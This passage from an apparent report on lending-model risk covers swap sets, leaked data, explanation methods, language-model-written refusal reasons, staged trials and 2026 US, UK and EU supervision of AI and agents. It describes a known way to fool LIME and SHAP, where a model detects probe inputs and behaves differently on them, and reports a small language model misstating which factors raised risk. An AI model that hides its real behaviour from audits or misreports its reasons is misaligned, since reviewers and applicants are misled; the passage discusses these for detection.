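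Fidelity also differs from accuracy, because a perfect copy reproduces the full model's mistakes. *Request for Information* (Mark and Nan Tie, 2021), a letter to American regulators, suggests that reviewers could examine a surrogate when a supplier keeps its model secret. It acknowledges that any discrepancy between the surrogate and the model is a model risk. A reviewer who sees only the surrogate cannot measure that discrepancy, so the supplier would at least have to run the hidden model on cases the reviewer chooses.

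### The swap set

The swap set consists of the cases that one model would approve and the other would refuse. Suppose the example lender runs the full model and a simple version on 10,000 test loans with known outcomes:

| Decision | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | Profit if approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 8,000 | 240 | 3% | $3,216,000 |
| Only the full model approves | 400 | 20 | 5% | $108,000 |
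| Only the simple model approves | 400 | 48 | 12% | −$76,800 |
| Both refuse | 1,200 | 300 | 25% | – |

The calculation needs only the two middle rows, because the models make the same profit or loss on all the other loans:

1. The full model's 400 extra approvals include 380 repaid loans and 20 defaults, which gives 380 × $600 − 20 × $6,000, or $108,000.
2. The simple model's 400 include 352 repaid loans and 48 defaults, which gives 352 × $600 − 48 × $6,000, a loss of $76,800.
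3. The full model is therefore worth $184,800 more.

Judged by accuracy alone, the two models look almost the same. The full model makes the correct decision on 84.9% of the loans and the simple one on 84.3%, where a correct decision means approving a borrower who repaid or refusing one who defaulted.

The $184,800 comes from a difference of 28 defaults, some of which could be due to luck. If defaults are independent, the 95% interval runs from about $84,000 to $286,000. The test also covers only loans that the lender made, so it can't show which model is more accurate for applicants the lender previously refused.

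Both models approved 8,400 loans in this example. If one had approved many more than the other, the swap set would have reflected both how well each model ranks borrowers and how strict it is. The lender can separate these effects by adjusting the simple model's threshold until both models approve the same number of loans.

### Why the models disagree

The full model's advantage could come from a real signal, leaked data, an artefact or chance. Chance is the easiest to test. The lender retrains both versions with different random seeds and compares them on fresh loans. If the applicants on whom the two versions disagree change with every seed, or the 28-default advantage disappears, the lender shouldn't accept the extra complexity.

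Leaked data are inputs that contain information from after the decision. Suppose reviewers remove the inputs one at a time and find that without "months since last contact", the full model's advantage falls from 28 defaults to three. They ask about the field and learn that staff overwrote it whenever they phoned a borrower, usually because of a missed payment, so a recent contact usually meant the borrower was already in trouble. The field can't contain that information for a new applicant, so almost all of the $184,800 would disappear in live use.

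An out-of-time test would not have caught this, because staff overwrote the field in later records too. Reviewers have to reconstruct what each field contained on the day of the application, or run the model in shadow mode on live applicants.

An artefact is a pattern in the records that would not hold for other applicants. For example, a branch in a prosperous town might enter zero when it doesn't know an applicant's savings, so the full model learns that people with no savings are safe borrowers. The pattern would keep working on new loans from that branch but fail elsewhere. Reviewers can look for artefacts by checking whether the full model's advantage over its simplified versions is concentrated in one branch, product or month.

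The full model may outperform a simplified version because it uses a real signal. For example, borrowers with large debts may default less often if they have been paying them down for a year, and a simplified version that uses only the current level of debt would miss this. If the signal is real, reviewers should be able to identify the input or interaction responsible, see the full model's advantage shrink when they remove it, and find the same pattern in later loans. Even then, they should look at some individual applications before accepting the explanation.

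### How much accuracy complexity buys

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that firms should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. She also argued that simpler models often lose little accuracy when the inputs are meaningful, as they are in lending. Others think the loss is too large. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, write that institutions are unwilling to give up the advantage of boosted trees over logistic regression.

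An older benchmark supports the critics. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) summarises a 2015 comparison of 41 methods, in which combining many models raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.05. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller gap on public credit and bankruptcy data. Two kinds of additive model, both more flexible than logistic regression, trailed boosted trees by about 0.01 and 0.02.

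The newest competitors are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that developers train in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. A lender supplies a table of past loans with their outcomes and a list of new applicants, and the network predicts the applicants' outcomes without further training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. TabPFN-3, a foundation model, had the highest average AUC at 0.764, compared with 0.750 for CatBoost, the best boosted-tree method. The researchers tuned CatBoost for each dataset but used TabPFN-3 as supplied.

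They also ran side tests that included logistic regression, without tuning any method. The table shows the AUCs from some of these tests alongside two other comparisons:

| Test | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues, later LendingClub loans | 0.665 | 0.669 | 0.674 (explainable boosting machine) |
| Baesens and colleagues, 750 loans per dataset | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 (TabPFN-3) |
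| Baesens and colleagues, 15% of borrowers default | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 (TabPFN-3) |
| Baesens and colleagues, 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 (TabPFN-3) |
| Pratama and Tseng, random fifth of a public dataset | 0.866 | 0.936 | 0.954 (five models combined) |

The advantage of boosted trees over logistic regression ranged from slightly below zero to 0.07. It was smallest when data or defaults were scarce, probably because there was too little evidence to learn interactions. It was also small on later LendingClub loans, where the explainable boosting machine performed best, although Schwartz and colleagues did not tune their models much.

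*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger advantage for the complex model on a random sample of older LendingClub loans, made between 2007 and 2011. The study measured the largest gap, at any risk cutoff, between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers whom a model rates as riskier than the cutoff. The gap was 40 percentage points for boosted trees and 29 for logistic regression. The two studies used different years and inputs, so random testing may not explain the difference between their results. But complex models can lose part of their lead on later cases, and Baesens and colleagues also tested on random splits.

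The largest gap in the table comes from Pratama and Tseng, whose data are the least convincing. Before cleaning, their dataset contained an applicant aged 144. Its inputs include the loan's interest rate and the lender's own risk grade, so the models could build on the lender's assessment. Pratama and Tseng did not test an additive model such as an explainable boosting machine, which might have closed much of the gap.

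A higher AUC may also be worth little at the threshold the lender uses. Pratama and Tseng's combined model had an AUC 0.014 higher than that of a random forest (an average of many trees), a difference they found was unlikely to be due to chance. Yet among 6,517 loans, it caught only six more defaults than the random forest and wrongly refused four fewer good borrowers. At the example lender's prices, that would save $38,400, or 1.7% of the cost of the random forest's mistakes. Compared with logistic regression, it would save $972,000. Both figures use thresholds that Pratama and Tseng chose without considering these prices, so a real lender's savings would be different.

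Better ranking can also come with worse probabilities. In Baesens and colleagues' tests, TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by a mean of 1.42 percentage points. Logistic regression was off by a mean of only 0.08 points. If the example lender used probabilities that were 1.42 points too low, it would approve some applicants whose true risk was about 10.5% and lose an expected $94 on each. Recalibration can correct the underestimate, but the lender has to check for it first.

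People may not understand simple models as well as they think. Dervovic and colleagues showed 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan the weights of small logistic regressions with two inputs. When asked how far the output would move if one input changed, participants most often said they didn't know, and most of the others were wrong. This is hard to judge because a weight's effect on the output depends on the starting risk. If an input has a weight of 1.61, increasing it by one unit multiplies the odds by five, which raises a 10% risk to 36% and a 25% risk to 63%.

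Participants did much better with a version that replaced the logistic curve with straight lines. But that version turns every risk below 7% into zero, so it is unsuitable for a lender that needs to tell a 1% risk from a 6% risk. Dervovic and colleagues did not tell participants what kind of model they were looking at, which made the task harder than a reviewer's job would be. A table of worked cases next to the weights might help reviewers as much as the simplified version would.

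### Equally accurate models that disagree

Models with the same accuracy can make different decisions about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Two models that are each wrong about 5% of applicants may be wrong about the same people or entirely different ones, so they can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 10% of applicants.

Suppose the lender trains ten versions of the loan model that differ only in their random seed, and all ten earn about the same on test loans. Any two versions disagree on 3% of applicants, but for 9% of applicants, at least one version approves and at least one refuses. This 9% is the ambiguity of the set. A related measure, the discrepancy, is the largest share of decisions that would change if the lender replaced its chosen version with one of the others.

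The swap set between two such versions might contain 400 applicants whom only the first approves and 400 whom only the second approves, with 34 defaults in each group. The lender would earn $15,600 either way, so it would have no financial reason to prefer one version. The decision for those 800 applicants would depend on a random number used in training. Simple models can also disagree in this way. Han's two logistic regressions disagreed about some applicants despite having almost identical AUCs.

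The lender can average the predictions of all ten versions, so the result depends less on any one seed. It can also send the ambiguous 9% to a person, although a person may have no better basis for deciding. Multiplicity also gives some support to Rudin's position, because when many different models predict equally well, one of them is more likely to be simple, though the lender still has to look for it.

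### How explanations can mislead

Firms that keep the complex model often use a simpler calculation to explain each decision. LIME, one common method, fits a linear surrogate model for a single applicant. It generates many similar applicants, runs the complex model on them, and fits the surrogate to the outputs, giving the most weight to the applicants closest to the real one. The surrogate's coefficients become the explanation.

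SHAP, the other common method, divides a prediction among the inputs. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. In the two-input example, low earners with high debt have a predicted risk of 10%, or 5.5 points above average. If income comes first, it adds 2 points and debt adds 3.5. If debt comes first, the figures are reversed. SHAP therefore assigns 2.75 points to each input. The explanation doesn't show that 1.5 of the 5.5 points come from the combination of the two.

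LIME and SHAP can explain the same model differently. On Pratama and Tseng's combined model, the two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs but ranked them in a different order, and LIME's top input ranked eleventh under SHAP. Income raised the predicted risk for about half of applicants and lowered it for the rest. Some of this variation may be real, because a high income is weaker evidence of low risk if the applicant wants a very large loan, but it makes any general statement about income unreliable.

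Even an accurate account of the model can mislead an applicant about the decision. A previous default was one of the leading inputs in Pratama and Tseng's logistic regression, but it ranked 16th of 17 in the combined model. They attribute this to the lender's risk grade, which already reflected past defaults. An applicant refused partly because of an old default would see "loan grade" as a reason and might never learn that the default contributed.

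Slack and co-authors showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer can fool LIME and SHAP, because both run the model on invented applicants, many of whom look unlike real ones. The developer trains a detector to tell real applicants from invented ones, then builds a model that applies a different rule to each group. The model might refuse real applicants from certain neighbourhoods but judge invented ones by income. The explanation method mostly tests the income rule, so it reports that income drives the decisions.

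Reviewers have a good chance of catching this if they measure fidelity on real applications, because a surrogate based on income would disagree with the model about many of the people the model refused. Reviewers can also compare the model's decisions on real applicants who live in different neighbourhoods but are otherwise alike. The same problem can arise without dishonesty, because a model's behaviour on impossible applicants may have little to do with its behaviour on real ones.

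### Explanations written by language models

American lenders have to tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal, and customers find lists of weights hard to read, so some firms may want a language model to write the explanation. Geng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash would give the right reasons for the predictions of a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model, each with 24 inputs.

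When the researchers supplied the ranked list of reasons, the language models copied it almost perfectly. In 3,000 answers there was one mistake, in which Claude changed "past 2 years" to "past 2 months" in the name of an input. The results were very different when the language models received only the applicant's details, the outcome and the predicted probability, and had to work out the four most important inputs themselves:

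| Prompt | Share of the true top four found, logistic regression | Share found, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6% to 20% | 10% to 23% |
| Two worked examples | 18% to 52% | 20% to 38% |

Choosing four of the 24 inputs at random would find 17% of the right ones on average, so without examples the language models did little better than chance, and in some cases worse. They probably named the factors that usually matter in lending, whatever the scoring model had used. Newer language models might guess better, but one applicant's details and a single probability don't contain enough information to identify what drove the prediction.

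Giving a language model the reasons for a prediction doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. Pratama and Tseng gave Microsoft's Phi-2, a small language model, the main factors behind a prediction and whether each raised or lowered the risk of default. The applicant earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the combined model put the chance of default at 94%. Phi-2 wrote that the applicant's age, income and venture plans raised the risk, although the attributions showed that all three had lowered it. It didn't mention the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor.

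This is one case with an old and very small language model, and Pratama and Tseng say that it can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur. They propose three automatic checks that would have caught it:

1. Every factor in the text was among those supplied.
2. The text gives each factor the right direction.
3. The text mentions the largest factor.

If a text fails any of these checks, the lender can instead send a fixed template filled in with the calculated reasons. Checking the direction requires a program that can reliably tell whether a sentence means "raised" or "lowered", so the lender should test that program too. The checks only compare the text with the attributions, so if LIME and SHAP disagree, a text can pass all three and still give the applicant a doubtful reason.

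### When the simple model should replace the full one

The simple model should replace the full one if the full model's advantage disappears on later loans, depends on leaked data or an artefact, or is worth less than the extra cost of running and checking it. Schwartz and colleagues cite the European Banking Authority's recommendation to avoid overly complex models when simpler ones give similar results. The lender may also prefer the simple model when few past loans have defaulted, because the full model's advantage is hard to establish.

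If the full model's advantage is real and large, a lender that replaced it would see more defaults and refuse more people who would have repaid. The lender can first try to add the missing signal to the simple model. One method that Schwartz and colleagues tested takes yes-or-no questions from very small decision trees, such as whether debt is high and income is low, and uses the answers as extra inputs in a logistic regression. It was less accurate than boosted trees in their tests. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* instead adds a separate correction to the logistic regression, so a reviewer can see how much of each applicant's score comes from the part that is harder to interpret.

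Suppose the example lender handles 10,000 applications a year, and the full model costs $60,000 a year more than the simple one in data, validation and monitoring. The full model's advantage of $184,800 exceeds that cost, as does the low end of the interval, $84,000. But if adding one pair term for income and debt lets the simple model avoid 20 of the 28 extra defaults, with the number of approvals unchanged, the full model's advantage falls to $52,800. That is less than its extra cost, so the lender would do better with the improved simple model.

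## Deciding whether and how far to use the model

The lender's preferred version of the model may still not be good enough to use. If whoever decides sees the test results before setting the standard for approval, they can usually find a reason to approve a model they already want.

### Pass marks written before the test

An acceptance threshold is a pass mark for one test, set before anyone sees the result. Suppose the example lender expects 5% of the borrowers it approves to default. It plans to test the model on 1,000 such loans from a later period, and will accept the model if no more than 60 of the borrowers defaulted. Luck can still let a bad model pass or make a good one fail, but a larger test reduces both risks:

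| True default rate | Expected profit per loan | Chance of passing with 1,000 loans (limit of 60) | Chance of passing with 4,000 loans (limit of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $270 | 93% | Over 99% |
| 7% | $138 | 12% | Under 1% |
| 9.1% | About zero | Under 0.1% | Almost none |

These figures assume that defaults are independent, so a real test would be somewhat less reliable.

Suppose that 63 of the 1,000 borrowers defaulted, and a manager says that 65 would have been a reasonable limit. Raising the limit from 60 to 65 would increase the chance that a model with a true default rate of 7% passes from 12% to 29%. The manager may be right that 60 was too strict, but the lender should set the new limit first and then test the model on fresh loans.

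With many tests, even a good model will probably fail one by chance, so the lender has to decide in advance how to respond to each failure. The lender might reject an agent that makes one payment outside the approved list, but only collect more data if a model's AUC is slightly low.

### Independent challenge

The people who built a model usually want the lender to use it, so someone else should judge the results. American supervisors call this "effective challenge". According to the Federal Reserve's guidance, the challengers need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the firm to get changes made.

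The reviewers who discovered that staff had overwritten "months since last contact" had to know enough about the data to ask how the field was filled in, be willing to report a finding that wiped out most of the model's advantage, and have the power to delay the launch. A bank can't guarantee all three just by creating a separate validation unit, and under the guidance, the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on the bank's structure.

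Reviewers can also be too cautious, because people may blame them for approving a model that fails but rarely for blocking a good one. Rejecting the full model in the earlier comparison would have cost the example lender $184,800 a year before running costs. A written record of the pass marks and any exceptions makes both mistakes easier to see later.

### Refusal, restricted use and full use

The lender doesn't have to choose between using the model for everything and not using it at all. Take the 10,000 applicants in the conformal prediction example. The lender could let the model approve everyone with a predicted default probability below 9.1%, or only those below 3%:

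| Automatic approvals | Loans | Defaults | Profit | Profit if every default rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9.1% | 8,525 | 220 | $3,663,000 | $2,211,000 |
| Below 3% | 5,000 | 25 | $2,835,000 | $2,670,000 |

The restriction reduces profit by 23% if default rates match the model's predictions, but raises it by 21% if they are twice as high. In practice, the reduction would be smaller, because the lender could still use a person or its existing process to assess the other applicants.

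A restriction works only if the lender can identify the cases the model gets wrong. If the errors are concentrated among applicants far from the training data, the lender can tighten the input limits. If the model ranks borrowers well but underestimates every risk, recalibrating and retesting it may be enough. But if confident mistakes are scattered across all kinds of applicants, there is no group to exclude, and the lender should reject the model. Some exclusions may also be illegal, for example if the lender treats applicants differently because of their age.

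### What shadow running can detect

Before using the model for decisions, the lender can run it in shadow mode on live applications. A lender that receives 10,000 applications a year would cover about 770 in four weeks. A fault that affects one application in 200 has a 98% chance of occurring at least once in that time, though someone still has to notice it. Typical faults are a field that arrives in a new format, a payslip that a language model can't read, or an answer that takes too long.

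Shadow running also shows which applicants the model and the existing process would decide differently (the swap set), but the lender learns the outcomes for only one of the two groups in it. A year later, the lender will know what happened to borrowers whom the existing process approved and the model would have refused, but not to applicants whom only the model would have approved, because it didn't lend to them. Shadow running also can't show how people will react to the model once it is in use. For example, brokers may learn which loan purpose to state.

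### A trial with small limits

In a trial, the model decides some real cases. The lender might let it decide a random 10% of applications, with a cap on the size and number of loans. Random selection makes the other 90% a fair comparison. The trial can show how the model's extra approvals perform and who accepts the loans. Applicants whom other lenders have refused may be more likely to accept, so the borrowers can be riskier on average than the approved applicants as a whole.

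The results arrive slowly. With monthly payments, and default defined as being 90 days overdue, the lender learns the following:

| Time since the loan | What the lender can learn |
|---|---|
| Same day | Whether the decision broke a rule or software failed |
| One month | Whether the borrower made the first payment |
| About four months | The earliest defaults |
| 12 months | The one-year default rate |
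| Three to five years | The final result, if the loan runs that long |

If the lender makes trial loans for three months, it has to wait 15 months from the start for a complete one-year default rate. Suppose the trial includes 500 loans and the model predicts 25 defaults. If the lender decides to stop using the model at 35 or more defaults, it has about a 3% chance of stopping a correct model. If the true default rate is 10%, the lender would stop the model about 99% of the time, but if it is 7%, only about half the time.

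Early defaults give a weaker warning. Suppose a fifth of a year's defaults occur within six months of the loan being made. The lender would then expect five by that point if the model is right and ten if the true rate is double what it predicts. Stopping at ten would again give a false alarm about 3% of the time, but would detect the doubled rate only 54% of the time. Few defaults in the first six months are therefore poor evidence that the model is safe to use more widely.

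### How quickly to widen the limits

Widening the limits before the outcomes arrive can cost far more than waiting. Suppose the lender makes 250 loans with the model in the first quarter and doubles the number each quarter. By the end of the year it has made 3,750 loans, and only the earliest have a one-year result. If the true default rate is 15%, the expected loss on those loans is $1.46 million. At a steady 250 loans a quarter, it would have been $390,000.

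If the model is good, waiting gives up about $60,500. The extra 2,750 loans are about a third of what the lender would normally approve in a year, so they would bring in roughly a third of the model's $184,800 advantage. Widening the model's use quickly would add about $1.07 million in losses if the model is bad, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a model that bad is below about 5%. The case for waiting is stronger once we include what the old process would have earned on the same applications, which this calculation leaves out.

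Agents and trading programs often produce results within days, so the firm can raise their limits sooner. But a successful trial with small amounts may be weak evidence of how they will perform with large ones. Orders 100 times bigger can move the price against the firm, and a fraudster may ignore an agent that can pay only $50, then attack it when the limit rises to $5,000. The firm should treat each increase as a new trial and be able to return to the previous limit quickly.

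### The stability index as a trigger for review

After the launch, the lender needs to know when to test the model again. An update from a language model's provider is one reason, and a change in the applicants is another. The population stability index can flag the second. If applicants were split 50/50 between low and high debt in the training data and the split is now 40/60, the index is

(0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4/0.5) + (0.6 − 0.5) × ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.022 + 0.018 = 0.04

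It would be the same if the split had moved to 60/40, and in both cases it is well below the usual threshold for action. But suppose 3% of low-debt borrowers default and 8% of high-debt borrowers do. The average profit per loan would fall from $237 to $204, or by 14%. If the split had moved the other way, profit would have risen by the same amount.

The usual thresholds of 0.1 and 0.25 are conventions. They don't take account of how much an input matters to profit, or of how many cases the lender has. Even if nothing has changed, chance differences between two samples give an average index of about

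(B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

where B is the number of bands and n and m are the sample sizes. With ten bands, 10,000 training cases and 100 new applicants, the average is 0.09, and the index would exceed 0.1 more than a third of the time. With 100,000 cases in each sample, the average is below 0.001, so an index of 0.04 would be a real change that the rule of thumb ignores.

The lender can set better thresholds by drawing many random samples from the training data, each the size of a month's applications, and recording how high the index goes by chance. It should separately estimate how much a change would cost. It should also set a separate trigger for early missed payments, because the index does not measure repayment.

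### Whether people catch a model's mistakes

Restricted use often means that a person approves each decision, but experiments give reason to doubt that people notice a model's mistakes. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict, with a model's help, whether borrowers would repay loans and how defendants released before trial would behave. The workers couldn't judge the accuracy of the model's predictions or their own, and they didn't rely on the model more when it performed better.

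Showing people how the model works may not help either. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see a simple model's inputs and weights were worse at correcting its large mistakes than those who could not, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Professionals did better in a real case, the screening of calls about child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when a software fault had caused it to display an incorrect risk score. Unlike most participants in online experiments, these staff had experience of the work and information about each case beyond the score. A loan officer who sees only the model's inputs and its answer lacks that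 extra information, and so is less well placed to notice a wrong answer.

A lender can measure its reviewers' accuracy by adding past applications with known outcomes, and some deliberately wrong scores, to their normal work. If they catch 30 of 50 planted mistakes, the catch rate is 60%, with an approximate interval of 46% to 74%. If they also refused 40% of good applicants, the reviews in the conformal prediction example would not be worth doing, because the break-even error rate there was 39%.

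Supervisors have similar concerns about reviews that are only a formality. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* says that reviewers may need the authority, knowledge and time to reject, change or stop an action. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) quotes the OCC's phrase for a review that falls short of this, "a nominal click". Tracking how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the model can help a bank spot such reviews. A low rate of disagreement proves little by itself, because the model might be good.

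### The American guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7, the model guidance that American banks had followed since 2011, with SR 26-2. The new guidance divides validation into three parts:

1. Conceptual soundness covers the model's design, assumptions and data. If theory is of little help, reviewers may use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others.
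2. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. If errors persistently exceed the bank's own thresholds, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.
3. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

SR 26-2 ties the amount of work to a model's materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and how much the bank's decisions rely on it. A bank may need only to list and monitor a model it considers immaterial, and watch for conditions that would make it material. Under the guidance, banks should also consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions. For example, ten loan models that use the same faulty income data could fail together, even if each had passed its own validation.

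Validation normally comes before a model's first use, but the Federal Reserve allows exceptions, such as an urgent business need. In the example, unemployment might rise so fast that the old loan model starts approving loans that lose money, and the lender might want to use its replacement before the reviewers have finished. Sound practice would then be to tell the people who rely on the new model about its limitations, and to limit its use or monitor it more closely. A cap on the number of loans would work well here, because nobody yet knows how large the new model's errors are.

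The guidance is not binding, and departing from it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also excludes agents and generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers the example loan model, which turns data into a probability, but not a language model that reads the applicant's payslips. The bank still has to choose suitable controls for the language model. The guidance also leaves out fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so software like Knight Capital's order system probably wouldn't count as a model, despite the damage it did.

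OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, promised a joint request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request would invite comments but impose no rules. The agencies were still planning it in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and do not appear to have published it by the end of November. The FDIC has published a separate request about its examinations of banks' technology. In it, the FDIC asks how examiners can tell unsafe use of new technology from properly controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

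### The OCC's framework for agents and language models

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its own examiners. The title is the federal government's new term for AI in general, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots as well as anything more advanced. It applies mainly to the generative models and agents that the April guidance excluded.

The framework has 16 components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. They are purpose (what the system may do), risk (the consequences if it goes wrong), control (preventing harmful actions), oversight (who monitors the system and who is accountable for it), resilience (containing and recovering from failures) and assurance (evidence that the controls work). Some components belong to more than one pillar.

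Technical sophistication matters less than what the system can do. The OCC's example is a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Seven factors can affect the rating, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026): the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well the bank can explain the output, and where the system came from. Crowell & Moring gives the four illustrative tiers:

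| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical | Acts directly with some or full autonomy, has a large impact, and is hard to reverse | Payment agents, real-time credit decisions |
| 2. High | Acts while a person monitors it, or strongly influences a decision | AI-assisted loan assessment, messages that an agent sends to customers |
| 3. Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve | Summaries of documents for loan officers |
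| 4. Low | Takes no direct action and has no customer or financial data | General questions from employees |

The same language model could move through three of these tiers as the example lender gives it more to do. It would probably start in tier 3 if it only summarised payslips, rise to tier 2 if it recommended a decision, and reach tier 1 if it refused applicants by itself. The lender would need a new assessment at each step, even if the model never changed. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) similarly notes that, under the framework, a system approved for internal research may need another review before it affects decisions.

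### What the framework says on testing

The amount of testing should depend on what could go wrong. Arnold & Porter's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For Bank Use Of “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that limited testing may be enough for low-impact uses, while more consequential or autonomous systems could need broader tests of their performance, design and controls. National Law Review lists the kinds of test the framework mentions, including deliberate attacks and using one language model to judge another's answers. The judging model needs its own check because it may miss the same mistakes that the first model makes.

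Steptoe points out that a single validation before launch may not be enough for a system whose answers vary or whose provider can change it. Monitoring may need to cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). For example, an agent that pays 9,999 invoices correctly but sends $2 million to a criminal would still have a very high average accuracy.

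The OCC also suggests stating a system's limits in terms a bank can test. "Helps with payments" is too vague, but a program can check every log entry against "pays approved suppliers up to $500". According to Mayer Brown, activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. The definition of a surprise used for the example lender is similar, but it also requires the action to change a decision or cause a loss.

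None of this sets a pass mark for banks to meet. Mayer Brown describes the framework's language as largely permissive, since much of it covers what a bank "may" or "could" do. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. A bank has to work out for itself whether a 0.1% failure rate is acceptable for its payment agent, based on the size of its payments and the losses it can bear.

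### Britain and the European Union

Britain's equivalent for banks is SS1/23, which sets out what the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, expects. It took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk, including restricting a model's use and adjusting its output.

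SS1/23 also defines a model more broadly than SR 26-2. The American definition requires a quantitative estimate, but the British one allows both inputs and outputs to be qualitative. A language model that reads a business plan and describes the borrower as risky could therefore count as a model under SS1/23, which has no exclusion for generative AI.

The EU's AI Act, which is legally binding, treats AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. This category covers only individuals, so it excludes loans to companies. The duties for these systems will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026 as originally planned.

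The firm that develops such a system will have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, keep automatic logs, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system is suitably accurate, robust and secure. A lender that uses the system has duties such as assigning competent people to oversee it, monitoring it, and assessing its effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. A lender that builds its own loan model will usually have both sets of duties. The Act mentions people's tendency to rely too much on automated output. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy or catch rate, so a lender needs its own thresholds even under the strictest of these regimes.

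### Flexible guidance and the gaps it leaves

The best argument for flexible guidance is that old rules can fit new systems badly. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful adoption. For example, no bank could explain every parameter in a model with billions of them. Fixed technical rules could also become outdated within months. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

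American Banker nevertheless objects that the agencies removed the old framework for generative AI and agents without replacing it. Examiners would still ask a bank how it tests and monitors these systems, but the bank would have no agreed standard to prepare for. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to deal with the risks, even if supervisors consider definitive guidance impractical.

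The OCC's framework answers part of this objection, according to Arnold & Porter, but it covers only the banks that the OCC supervises. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), although many of the largest are national banks. The state agencies' umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners in September.

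Examiners have also lost some of their power to insist on changes. Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, reports that a new OCC and FDIC rule raises the threshold for formal criticism. According to Crowell & Moring, since 2 November 2026 it has required an actual violation of banking or related law, or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk, so a possible future violation isn't enough by itself.

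That could mean supervisors do little to protect small groups of customers. The example lender's $63,000 loss on young self-employed borrowers would be tiny for a bank with $30 billion in assets, so an examiner might have no grounds for formal criticism unless the bank had also broken the law.

Supervisors can still learn a lot by asking questions. In October 2026, American agencies were asking banks what limits they place on agents, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how banks can shut the systems down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. A bank can answer such questions from its records if it has written down its pass marks, its trial results and its reasons for each increase in its limits.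 Otherwise it will have to reconstruct those reasons later, possibly after something has gone wrong.
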